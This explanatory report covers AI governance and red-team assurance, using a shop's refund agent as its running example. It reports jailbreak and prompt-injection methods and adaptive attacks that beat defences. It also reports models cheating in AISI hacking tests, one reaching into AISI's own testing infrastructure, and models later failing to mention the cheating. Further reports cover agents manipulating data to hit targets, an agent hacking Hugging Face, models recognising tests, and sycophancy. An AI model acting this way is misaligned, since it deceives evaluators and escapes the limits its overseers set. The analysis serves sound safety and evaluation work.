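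The other set of duties applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before such a system reaches the market, Article 9 requires its provider to test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, as the shop did. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change in unwanted ways with or without an attacker, so a provider has to look for both causes. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It tells providers to document stress tests and cybersecurity tests and to update them "when necessary", which leaves the timing to providers, who may not know that a new attack has made an old test obsolete.

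Article 72 adds post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This comes closer to requiring providers to show that controls keep working. But a weakness that no attacker has yet tried to exploit may not show up in the data.

An amendment to the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives providers of high-risk systems more time to comply. National Law Review dates it to 24 July 2026, with effect from 27 July. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for systems built into products. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products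 that already come under EU safety law.

Even if the shop serves customers in the EU, the AI Act doesn't oblige anyone to red team the refund agent as a whole. The agent will probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list doesn't include ordinary customer service. The company that developed the underlying model may have to test it with attacks under Article 55, but that duty doesn't cover the shop's email filter or payment software. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may do more to require testing. It applies because the agent handles customers' personal data, and its Article 32 lists regular testing of whether security measures work among the steps a company should take where appropriate. Britain kept the same provision after leaving the EU.

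### Washington's arrangements of 2026

The United States relied on voluntary arrangements in 2026, although it also issued an export-control order on one model, Claude Fable 5. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

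The benchmark measures how much damage a model could do in an attacker's hands, but not how well the model's safeguards keep attackers from using those abilities or how easily a stranger could trick an agent built on the model. The results are also hard for outsiders to use. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy organisations asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies understand what the framework requires, but their customers couldn't verify this because they couldn't read the framework.

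The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later statements). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached outside systems.

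The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
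- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

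The accord therefore supplies owners, reports and now some deadlines, but it doesn't set a level of risk that would block a release. A company could set up all four layers, find a serious weakness and still release the model while its engineers worked on a repair. Trump called the accord morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for later legislation.

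| Framework | Force | Testing before release | Duties after release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary | Suggests red teaming and other tests | Monitoring, regular checks of security, a way to switch the system off | The organisation's management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Testing, as one of the listed controls | Monitoring, internal audits, management reviews | Whoever the organisation authorises |
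| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Binding | Documented adversarial testing | Continuous assessment of risks, incident reports | The developer; the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Post-market monitoring, incident reports | The provider; national authorities can order withdrawal |
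| US executive order of 2 June | Voluntary for developers | Government access for up to 30 days | None for developers | The developer |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Controls that monitor models in training | Monitoring, internal and external checks, board oversight | Nobody named |

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An audit firm might accept a narrow brief or judge controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent review of the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. He runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from such rules, as the article discloses.

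Specialist AI evaluators have proposed a different list of conditions. In September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which argues that an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. It also says evaluators should have deep technical expertise, editorial control over their reports and the same access as the company's own senior risk staff. Those who signed, all in a personal capacity, include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Vals AI, which evaluate AI and could compete for the work.

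Both groups describe a good auditor in terms that suit their own members, though that doesn't make either list wrong. At the shop, an assurance firm would be good at checking whether every large refund was properly approved, and a red team at finding an email that gets around the approval. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of skill. Both groups stand to gain commercially, which is a reason to be careful when either argues that its own qualifications are the essential ones.

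Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the specialist groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Much of the argument concerns METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and helped investigate an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The spouse of one of the lead investigators later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from leading AI developers. Curi also quotes the head of AI at Booz Allen, which itself sells evaluations, as complaining that existing evaluations concentrate on performance.

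Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It considers evaluators independent if they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it. The forum's letter also excludes firms with other significant business, which matters more for large consultancies than for small non-profits.

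The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it. One question asks whether evaluation staff work for the AI company or its direct competitors at the same time. Someone who left the company last month, or is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. One person who assessed Anthropic for METR before the company's stock-market listing was in job talks with Anthropic, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure page, so METR had made the talks public even though the question didn't require it.

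By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that former employees are well placed to judge a model. Since disclosure would exclude nobody, this is a poor argument against it, though a good one for letting such people do evaluations. As a compromise, American heart associations let members of their medical guideline panels who have relevant ties to a company join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

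Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

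Some conflicts arise because auditors who work inside a company get to know its staff. In an interview for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, shares the worry. But he also argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. It is hard to give auditors that access without letting them grow close to the staff. Both critics also have professional interests here, since Chiodo works as an auditor and Edwards runs a consultancy.

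Transluce found that models gave more cautious answers when they inferred that the user worked at an AI laboratory. The effect was small on average, but evaluators whom a model identifies as staff could see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody has broken a rule. The forum's letter proposes protection from retaliation and funding that continues after an unwelcome report, but neither guarantees another invitation. For that, someone other than the AI company, such as a regulator or an insurer, would have to choose the evaluator. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it hired and paid the red team and will decide whether to hire it again next year.

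### Does alignment reward paperwork?

Suppose a rival shop has its own AI agent and also requires staff to approve every refund above £100. It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The approval rule has an owner, a written procedure and a training course, and the payment software releases the money only after someone clicks "approve". An auditor picks 60 of these refunds and finds that a trained, authorised employee approved every one. The auditor has done the audit correctly and reports no gaps.

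But one employee handles 600 of these requests in an eight-hour shift. With 48 seconds for each, the employee has too little time to open the account, find the order and read the emails, so they read the agent's summary and click. If a red team slipped in 50 false requests, the employee might approve 47 of them. The rival conforms fully because its procedure requires an approval, but the control hardly works, and nobody has measured whether the approvals stop any false requests.

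This can happen because an approval is much easier to check than a good decision. Fraunhofer FOKUS's checklist reflects this difficulty by listing questions such as whether a system "performs reliably in real-world conditions" among those that need an assessment in context instead of a yes or no. An organisation short of time will be tempted to do the yes-or-no items well and write something acceptable for the rest.

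Something similar seems to have happened under a real law, passed in New York City in 2021, that made audits compulsory for AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The group warns more generally that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people.

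Defenders of governance can reply that findings go unfixed without it. At the rival, somebody with a budget would have to hire more staff, and a red team's recommendation to do so could sit in a report for a year if it had no owner or deadline. Basu relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company had warnings but lacked someone who would act on them.

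But that example also supports the critics. OpenAI already had a published framework for managing severe risks at the time, and it wasn't enough. A rule that certain warnings automatically pause a project until a named person has answered them might have helped, although a company determined to go ahead can ignore its own rules.

The objection is strongest against requirements that an organisation can meet just by having a control. The rival could rewrite its procedure so that staff must catch at least 45 of 50 planted false requests. It would then fail its next audit, and the manager responsible for the control would have a reason to ask for more staff. The six companies in the accord face a similar choice before 31 January 2027. Their minimum standards could require only that a monitoring control exists, or they could specify how many planted violations it must catch. An auditor can confirm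 from documents that a control exists, but would have to see a test to confirm how many violations it catches.

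## What it means for a control to be effective

An insurer who asks whether the shop's agent is secure wants to know whether its controls are effective. Control effectiveness is how much a control reduces the risk it targets, under real conditions and over a stated period. NIST's definition of *control effectiveness* is less demanding, since it covers only whether a control contributes to reducing risk. A filter that stopped one malicious email in a thousand would meet NIST's definition, but it wouldn't reduce the risk enough for an insurer to lower the premium.

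In *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), a draft guide finalised in January 2022, NIST expects assessors to determine whether an organisation has implemented a control correctly, whether the control operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. Auditors also separate a control's design from its operation. The table applies these distinctions to the agent's input filter and refund cap.

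| Question | Input filter | Refund cap |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The shop has installed it | The payment software has a £100 limit in its settings |
| Is the design sound? | Partly: it screens emails but ignores the name and address fields in account records | Yes for the size of a refund, but it needs a separate limit on the number |
| Does it operate as intended? | Logs show whether it screened every email, including on the busiest days | Test refunds of £101 show whether the software rejects them |
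| Does it reduce harm? | The shop has to compare wrongful refunds with the filter on and off | No single automatic refund can cost more than £100 |

The cap is much easier to assess than the filter because it is a fixed rule. The shop can learn most of what it needs to know by testing a few refunds and checking that nobody can change the setting without permission. The filter's performance depends on what attackers write, so a few test emails show very little about how well it will work.

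### Design on one day, operation over months

Companies that provide services to other companies often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on their controls. The audit firm signed METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) on 16 December 2025, but its opinion covers only 1 August. The auditor concluded that METR's security controls were suitably designed to meet its commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The auditor did not examine Amazon Web Services, which hosts METR's platform, and assumed that Amazon's controls worked. The report also warns that controls may become inadequate when conditions change, and that people may stop following procedures.

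METR has committed to running regular penetration tests. Customers can learn about this commitment from a Type 1 report, but they need other evidence to know what the tests found.

A Type 2 report covers the design and operation of controls throughout a period and describes the auditor's tests and results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco and Best's written statement on cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans. The period is usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). At the shop, the auditor could pick 40 dates between February and November and check the logs to see whether the filter screened every email on those days. The January red-team report can't provide that evidence, even if the team was good.

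But a SOC 2 auditor judges how a control operates against the commitments the company has made. If the shop promises only that its filter screens every email, it could get a clean Type 2 report for a filter that does so but misses half the attacks. So the insurer should read the commitments before the auditor's opinion.

### How much of the risk a control removes

The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM) Standard Artifact* (2025) extends the institute's method for measuring information risk to cover controls. It assesses a control by three attributes. Capability, called "efficacy" in other FAIR documents, is the control's ability to do its job. Coverage is how much of the organisation, or how many of the threats, the control applies to. Reliability is the likelihood that the control works consistently when needed.

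Suppose the shop's filter blocks 90% of the malicious emails it screens when its rules are up to date, but only 30% when they are out of date, which is a tenth of the time. The average over the year is 84%. The FAIR Institute's *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls* makes the same distinction between a control's intended and degraded states, and combines the two to work out how much risk the control removes. If a fifth of attacks arrive through the name and address fields, which the filter never sees, it stops only 67% of all attacks, though the supplier could still truthfully advertise 90%.

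Even the 67% would not last, because more attackers will use address fields once they learn that the filter ignores those fields.

The method also has little practical evidence, and *Control Physiology* describes it as having "so far remained theoretical". In a simulation of ransomware attacks on a hospital, repeated 1,000 times, the controls' effectiveness differed from the FAIR formula's result by about 17%. In *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, the FAIR Institute accepts that data on some controls may be hard to find and that expert estimates may be the best option available. At the shop, that would mean asking a programmer to estimate how often the filter's rules go out of date.

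The FAIR model is more useful for showing how controls depend on each other. To detect an attack, the shop needs a record of it, somebody who reads the record, and the skill to tell an attack from an ordinary complaint. The shop logs everything, but it won't detect any attacks if nobody reads the logs.

In the model, reducing how often losses occur and reducing their size are also separate benefits. The filter makes wrongful refunds rarer, while the cap makes each one smaller without changing the attack success rate. If a red team reported only that rate, the cap would look useless.

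To find out how much harm the filter prevents, the shop has to test the agent with and without it. Suppose the team sends 1,000 malicious emails with the filter off, and the agent pays out on 30. With the filter on, 900 of the same emails are blocked, but the 100 that get through include 27 of the 30 that succeeded. The filter then blocks 90% of the malicious emails but reduces wrongful refunds by only 10%, because the agent would have refused most of the blocked emails anyway.

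Readers of a published result also need to know which controls were on. AISI switched off the developers' filters in the 2026 hacking tests that led to its security incident, because it wanted to find out what the models could do without them. Results from such a test describe a model's abilities and can't show how well the filters protect the public.

### What a clean test can establish

After 300 clean emails in January, the shop could be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%. For *n* clean and independent attempts, the 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which all *n* would fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 attempts.

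The 95% means that if the true rate were 1%, about one test in twenty would still come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

An attacker can also make many attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows how this chance falls as the team makes more attempts without a success, assuming the true success rate is the highest consistent with the test results.

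| Clean attempts by the testers | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the testers need about 58 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker can make. If they make only as many attempts as the attacker, the attacker's chance could still be 95%. Limiting the attacker's tries may be cheaper for the shop than paying for more testing. If the shop blocked each attacker after five tries, the 300 clean emails would be enough, because 1 − 0.99⁵ is 4.9%, but a blocked attacker can get more tries by opening another account.

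These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose the 300 emails were ten wordings, each sent 30 times. The team now knows a lot about those ten, but if copies of a wording tend to succeed or fail together, it has closer to ten observations than 300 about the other wordings an attacker might use. Ten observations with no successes are compatible with a success rate of 26%.

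Attempts made on the same day also share that day's conditions. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that the same evaluation of the same AI system can give different scores on different days. If the shop's filter lets emails through unscreened when the server is overloaded, 300 emails sent on a quiet afternoon would not reveal it.

An average success rate of 1% could also mean either that every wording works one time in a hundred or that one wording in a hundred works every time. In the second case, an attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of getting a refund, while an attacker who has seen the right wording on a forum needs to send only one email.

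Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. Staff can learn too, and can block an address after noticing 40 suspicious emails from it. The 63% therefore illustrates how quickly small risks add up, but the real figure could be higher or lower.

### Why a test may not resemble an attack

Many testing tools replay a fixed list of known attacks. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, which makes it useful for comparing versions of a system. Lempinen and colleagues name heavy reliance on such lists as one limitation of garak, a prominent tool for scanning language models. The people who build a defence can read the same lists and tune it to block those attacks. If they do, a good score shows only that the defence stops known attacks.

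An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack in response. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The result is strong evidence against trusting a near-zero rate from a fixed list, but weaker evidence about the shop. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, not how hard it was to beat. They also tested each defence on its own. A thief who wants £100 has fewer resources and has to get past a login check as well as the filter and the model. Nasr and colleagues would probably answer that a defence isn't secure just because today's thieves put in little effort, and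 good attacks do tend to become easier once somebody has found them.

Testers may also have less time or computing power than attackers. Computing power matters more as people use AI agents to carry out attacks. AISI reported in 2026 that standard tests limit how much computing power an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. A test with a low limit could therefore make a defence look stronger than it is against an attacker who uses more computing power.

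Automated scoring causes further errors. Lempinen and colleagues used a language model to judge whether attacks had worked, and it was right 92% of the time. Even at that accuracy, false alarms can outnumber real successes when successes are rare. If an attack succeeds in 3 of 300 attempts, and the judge is wrong 8% of the time in both directions, it will report about 27 successes, of which about 24 are false alarms. Missed successes are more dangerous, especially if a wording that fools the agent also fools the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for a similar reason. The shop can more easily ignore the agent's replies and count the payments in its accounts.

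Finally, a model may break the rules of a test, or behave differently because it has recognised one. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined tests of hacking ability whose rules set out what the model could attack. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, meaning it went outside the task or did something the rules prohibited. GPT-5.4, one of the five models, cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When one test had no solution because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model tried to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure instead.

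Asking the models afterwards what they had done was unreliable, since they often didn't mention the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often left it out too, though AISI doesn't claim that the models meant to deceive anyone. AISI therefore reviews its records by hand. It believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it can't be certain.

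Such cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so a safety tester would overestimate the danger. The greater risk for the shop is underestimating it, because an agent might recognise a test email and take more care than usual. Models can sometimes work out a lot about a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. This doesn't show that the agent behaved any better as a result, and Transluce found that models were only slightly more cautious on average when they thought they were talking to AI laboratory staff. Even so, these findings give the shop a reason to make its test emails look real.

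### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

Even a realistic test produces a success rate or a number of hours, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect. A safety case is one way to connect the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to help with a certain harm, or that it has the ability but controls keep people from using that ability.

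*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical AI assistant. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000. The main idea is that safeguards make misuse take longer, so some attackers will give up before they succeed.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red teamers then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each person has gotten useful answers to over time. The developer adds time for safeguards that are easier to test separately. For example, banning red teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds the time that a real attacker would lose by getting around a ban.

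The next step turns time into risk. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards enter through *p*(*t*). If an attacker needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards, it takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success, where *E*(*r*) is the time the red team needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. The developer calculates *R* with the assistant and subtracts *R* for a world without it. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

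In a simplified example with invented numbers, there are 20 attempts a year, a success does £50 million of damage, and an attacker who finishes the work succeeds 10% of the time. Without the assistant, the work takes 150 days and 5% of attackers persist that long, so the expected harm is 20 × £50 million × 0.1 × 0.05, or £5 million a year. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 60 days and half of the attackers persist, so the expected harm rises to £50 million. The red team finds that safeguards add 40 days. Only 15% of attackers persist for 100 days, which reduces the expected harm to £15 million. The assistant with safeguards therefore adds £10 million a year in expected harm, and a developer with a threshold of £12 million could release it.

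The red team supplied only one of those numbers, the 40 days. If 30% of attackers, rather than 15%, would persist for 100 days, the assistant adds £25 million a year and fails, even though the safeguards and the test result are the same. It also adds £25 million if its release doubles the number of people who try. Nobody can measure either quantity well, because there are few such attackers and researchers can't survey them.

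Clymer and colleagues are open about this. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and list six assumptions, "some of which are false", which they think a developer can make cautious enough to compensate:

- A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
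- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The assumptions of independence and a fixed number of attempts look the most doubtful. If one attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone's evasion time falls at once, and people who would never have tried may start. In the invented example, the added risk would rise from £10 million to nearly £45 million even if nobody new tried. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a sudden failure. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still had work to do after the safeguards failed. Their hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month, which would be soon enough. However, they assumed that the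 jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts.

The argument also depends on the quality of the red team, whose members must be better at evading safeguards than the average novice attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring skilled contractors, paying them a bonus for evading the safeguards and replacing the weakest. The contractors should own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder may prefer a result that allows the release. They should have at least the resources of a real attacker, including permission to search for jailbreaks online and money to buy them. The developer shouldn't train its safeguards on the team's attacks, because the safeguards may then become good at stopping only this team. The exception is routine repairs that the developer would also make after release.

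These conditions would improve almost any red-team exercise, including the shop's. The rest of the method suits the shop less well because it assumes that an attacker needs days or weeks of help, which gives the developer time to react. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open question. A thief needs only one email and a few seconds, so the shop has to rely on limits that are already in place when the email arrives, such as the cap.

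For a developer with slower attackers, the method's main advantage is that a critic who thinks the release is too risky can say which number is wrong and recalculate the result. But much of the evidence in the example is "expert assessment", including the evidence that the requests are representative and that the six assumptions are cautious enough. A red-team result from before the release also can't support the final claim, that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available. That claim rests on the developer's promise to follow its own procedures and on a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards.

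## Why a single test does not settle effectiveness over time

The shop also has to account for a period that its test did not cover. Its red team attacked the refund agent in January, and the insurer is asking about December. The argument that the January result can't answer the insurer has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A test supports a claim about one version of a system, in one setting, against the attacks that the testers tried.
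2. The system changes.
3. The setting changes.
4. Attackers improve.
5. These changes can break a control without anybody noticing.
6. The test alone therefore does not establish that the control is effective later.

Concluding that the controls' effectiveness is "not established" is much weaker than concluding that they are ineffective. Someone whose last eye test was ten years ago may still see well, but the old result can't show it, because eyesight changes and people often don't notice. The shop's controls may likewise work as well in December as they did in January, or better.

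Premises 2 to 4 are factual claims that hold for some systems more than others. The argument depends most on premise 5, because if every broken control set off an alarm, the shop could rely on its January result until it heard one.

### One version, one setting, some attacks

Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED* that a decision to deploy AI concerns a whole system in its operating context, and that the evidence describes that configuration at one point in time.

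All tests are used to draw conclusions about untested cases, but those conclusions are harder to justify for language models than for bridges. An engineer who parks forty lorries on a bridge in January can let forty cross in December because engineers know roughly how fast steel and concrete weaken, and which differences between January and December matter. Nobody has comparable knowledge about language models, whose behaviour can depend on details that look irrelevant.

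*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which now includes models from 2026, gives agents a performance target and records whether they break rules to reach it. In two of its tasks, the agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. This is only one pair of tasks, but a tester who had tried just the grant renewal would have seen very little misbehavior.

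Test results can also depend on language. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared jailbreaks in American English and Mexican Spanish. It warns that an overall score describes a model's safety only if the English results are representative, and its findings cast doubt on that. The specific request also explained more of the variation in results than the model did. If the shop's red team wrote only in English, its result is little evidence of how the agent treats customers who write in Spanish.

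### The system changes

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. The offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

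OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem by weakening the main signal that had limited sycophancy. One change was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day.

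Suppose a company had tested on 23 April how ChatGPT responded to angry users. Two days later, an update to GPT-4o meant the result no longer described the service, although the company had done nothing. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't proactively announced it. The old version was back by the end of the month, and the result was accurate again. The episode involved no attack, and sycophancy isn't a security failure. OpenAI had also tested the updated version, so the episode shows a gap in its tests as well as the effect of a change.

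Badagi and colleagues warn that a provider's update can silently change how a model responds to every prompt in an application. Providers also withdraw old models on their own timetable, so an organization that insists on a fixed version will eventually have to switch to another.

Companies also change models themselves, for example by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on their own examples, such as a shop's past correspondence. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples contain nothing harmful, a finding that *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces to 2023. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) suspect that most well-intentioned developers don't know they are releasing a less safe model. *SafeTune* (2026) compared 16 models fine-tuned on harmless material, in fields such as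 mathematics and medicine, with their originals. Fifteen did worse on a combined refusal score from seven benchmarks, and the largest fall was 64.5 percentage points.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier research for why training on something unrelated could easily disturb the effects of safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or it may depend on a small share of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

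Fine-tuning can make a model less safe without making it worse at its job, so a company that checks only the model's work can miss the change. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether general damage to the model explains the loss of safety. Fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 percentage points, while random changes of the same size to the model's parameters had no detectable effect. In another experiment, a model trained to summarise articles in English, Korean and Chinese wrote better summaries, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points.

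The size of these effects is uncertain. *Lost in Refusal* relied on an automated judge and questions how far to trust such measurements. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly with seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Some of the reported falls may therefore be partly noise, but noise alone is unlikely to have moved 15 of 16 models in the same direction.

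Replacing a model with its successor is a bigger change, and it can make misbehaviour more or less common. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* tested older and newer versions from nine model families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of these changes were distinguishable from sampling noise, and both were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

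Studies of jailbreaks are similarly mixed. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models. The success rate was 19.0% against the second generation, 33.7% against the third and 12.3% against the fourth, although three runs per model are too few to establish the order statistically. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, but the attacking model had also changed between the two rounds. *JailMeter* (2026), however, reports that jailbreaks generally succeed less often against newer models in the Llama and GPT families. An upgrade may well reduce risk on average, but the insurer is covering one particular agent, which may not follow the average.

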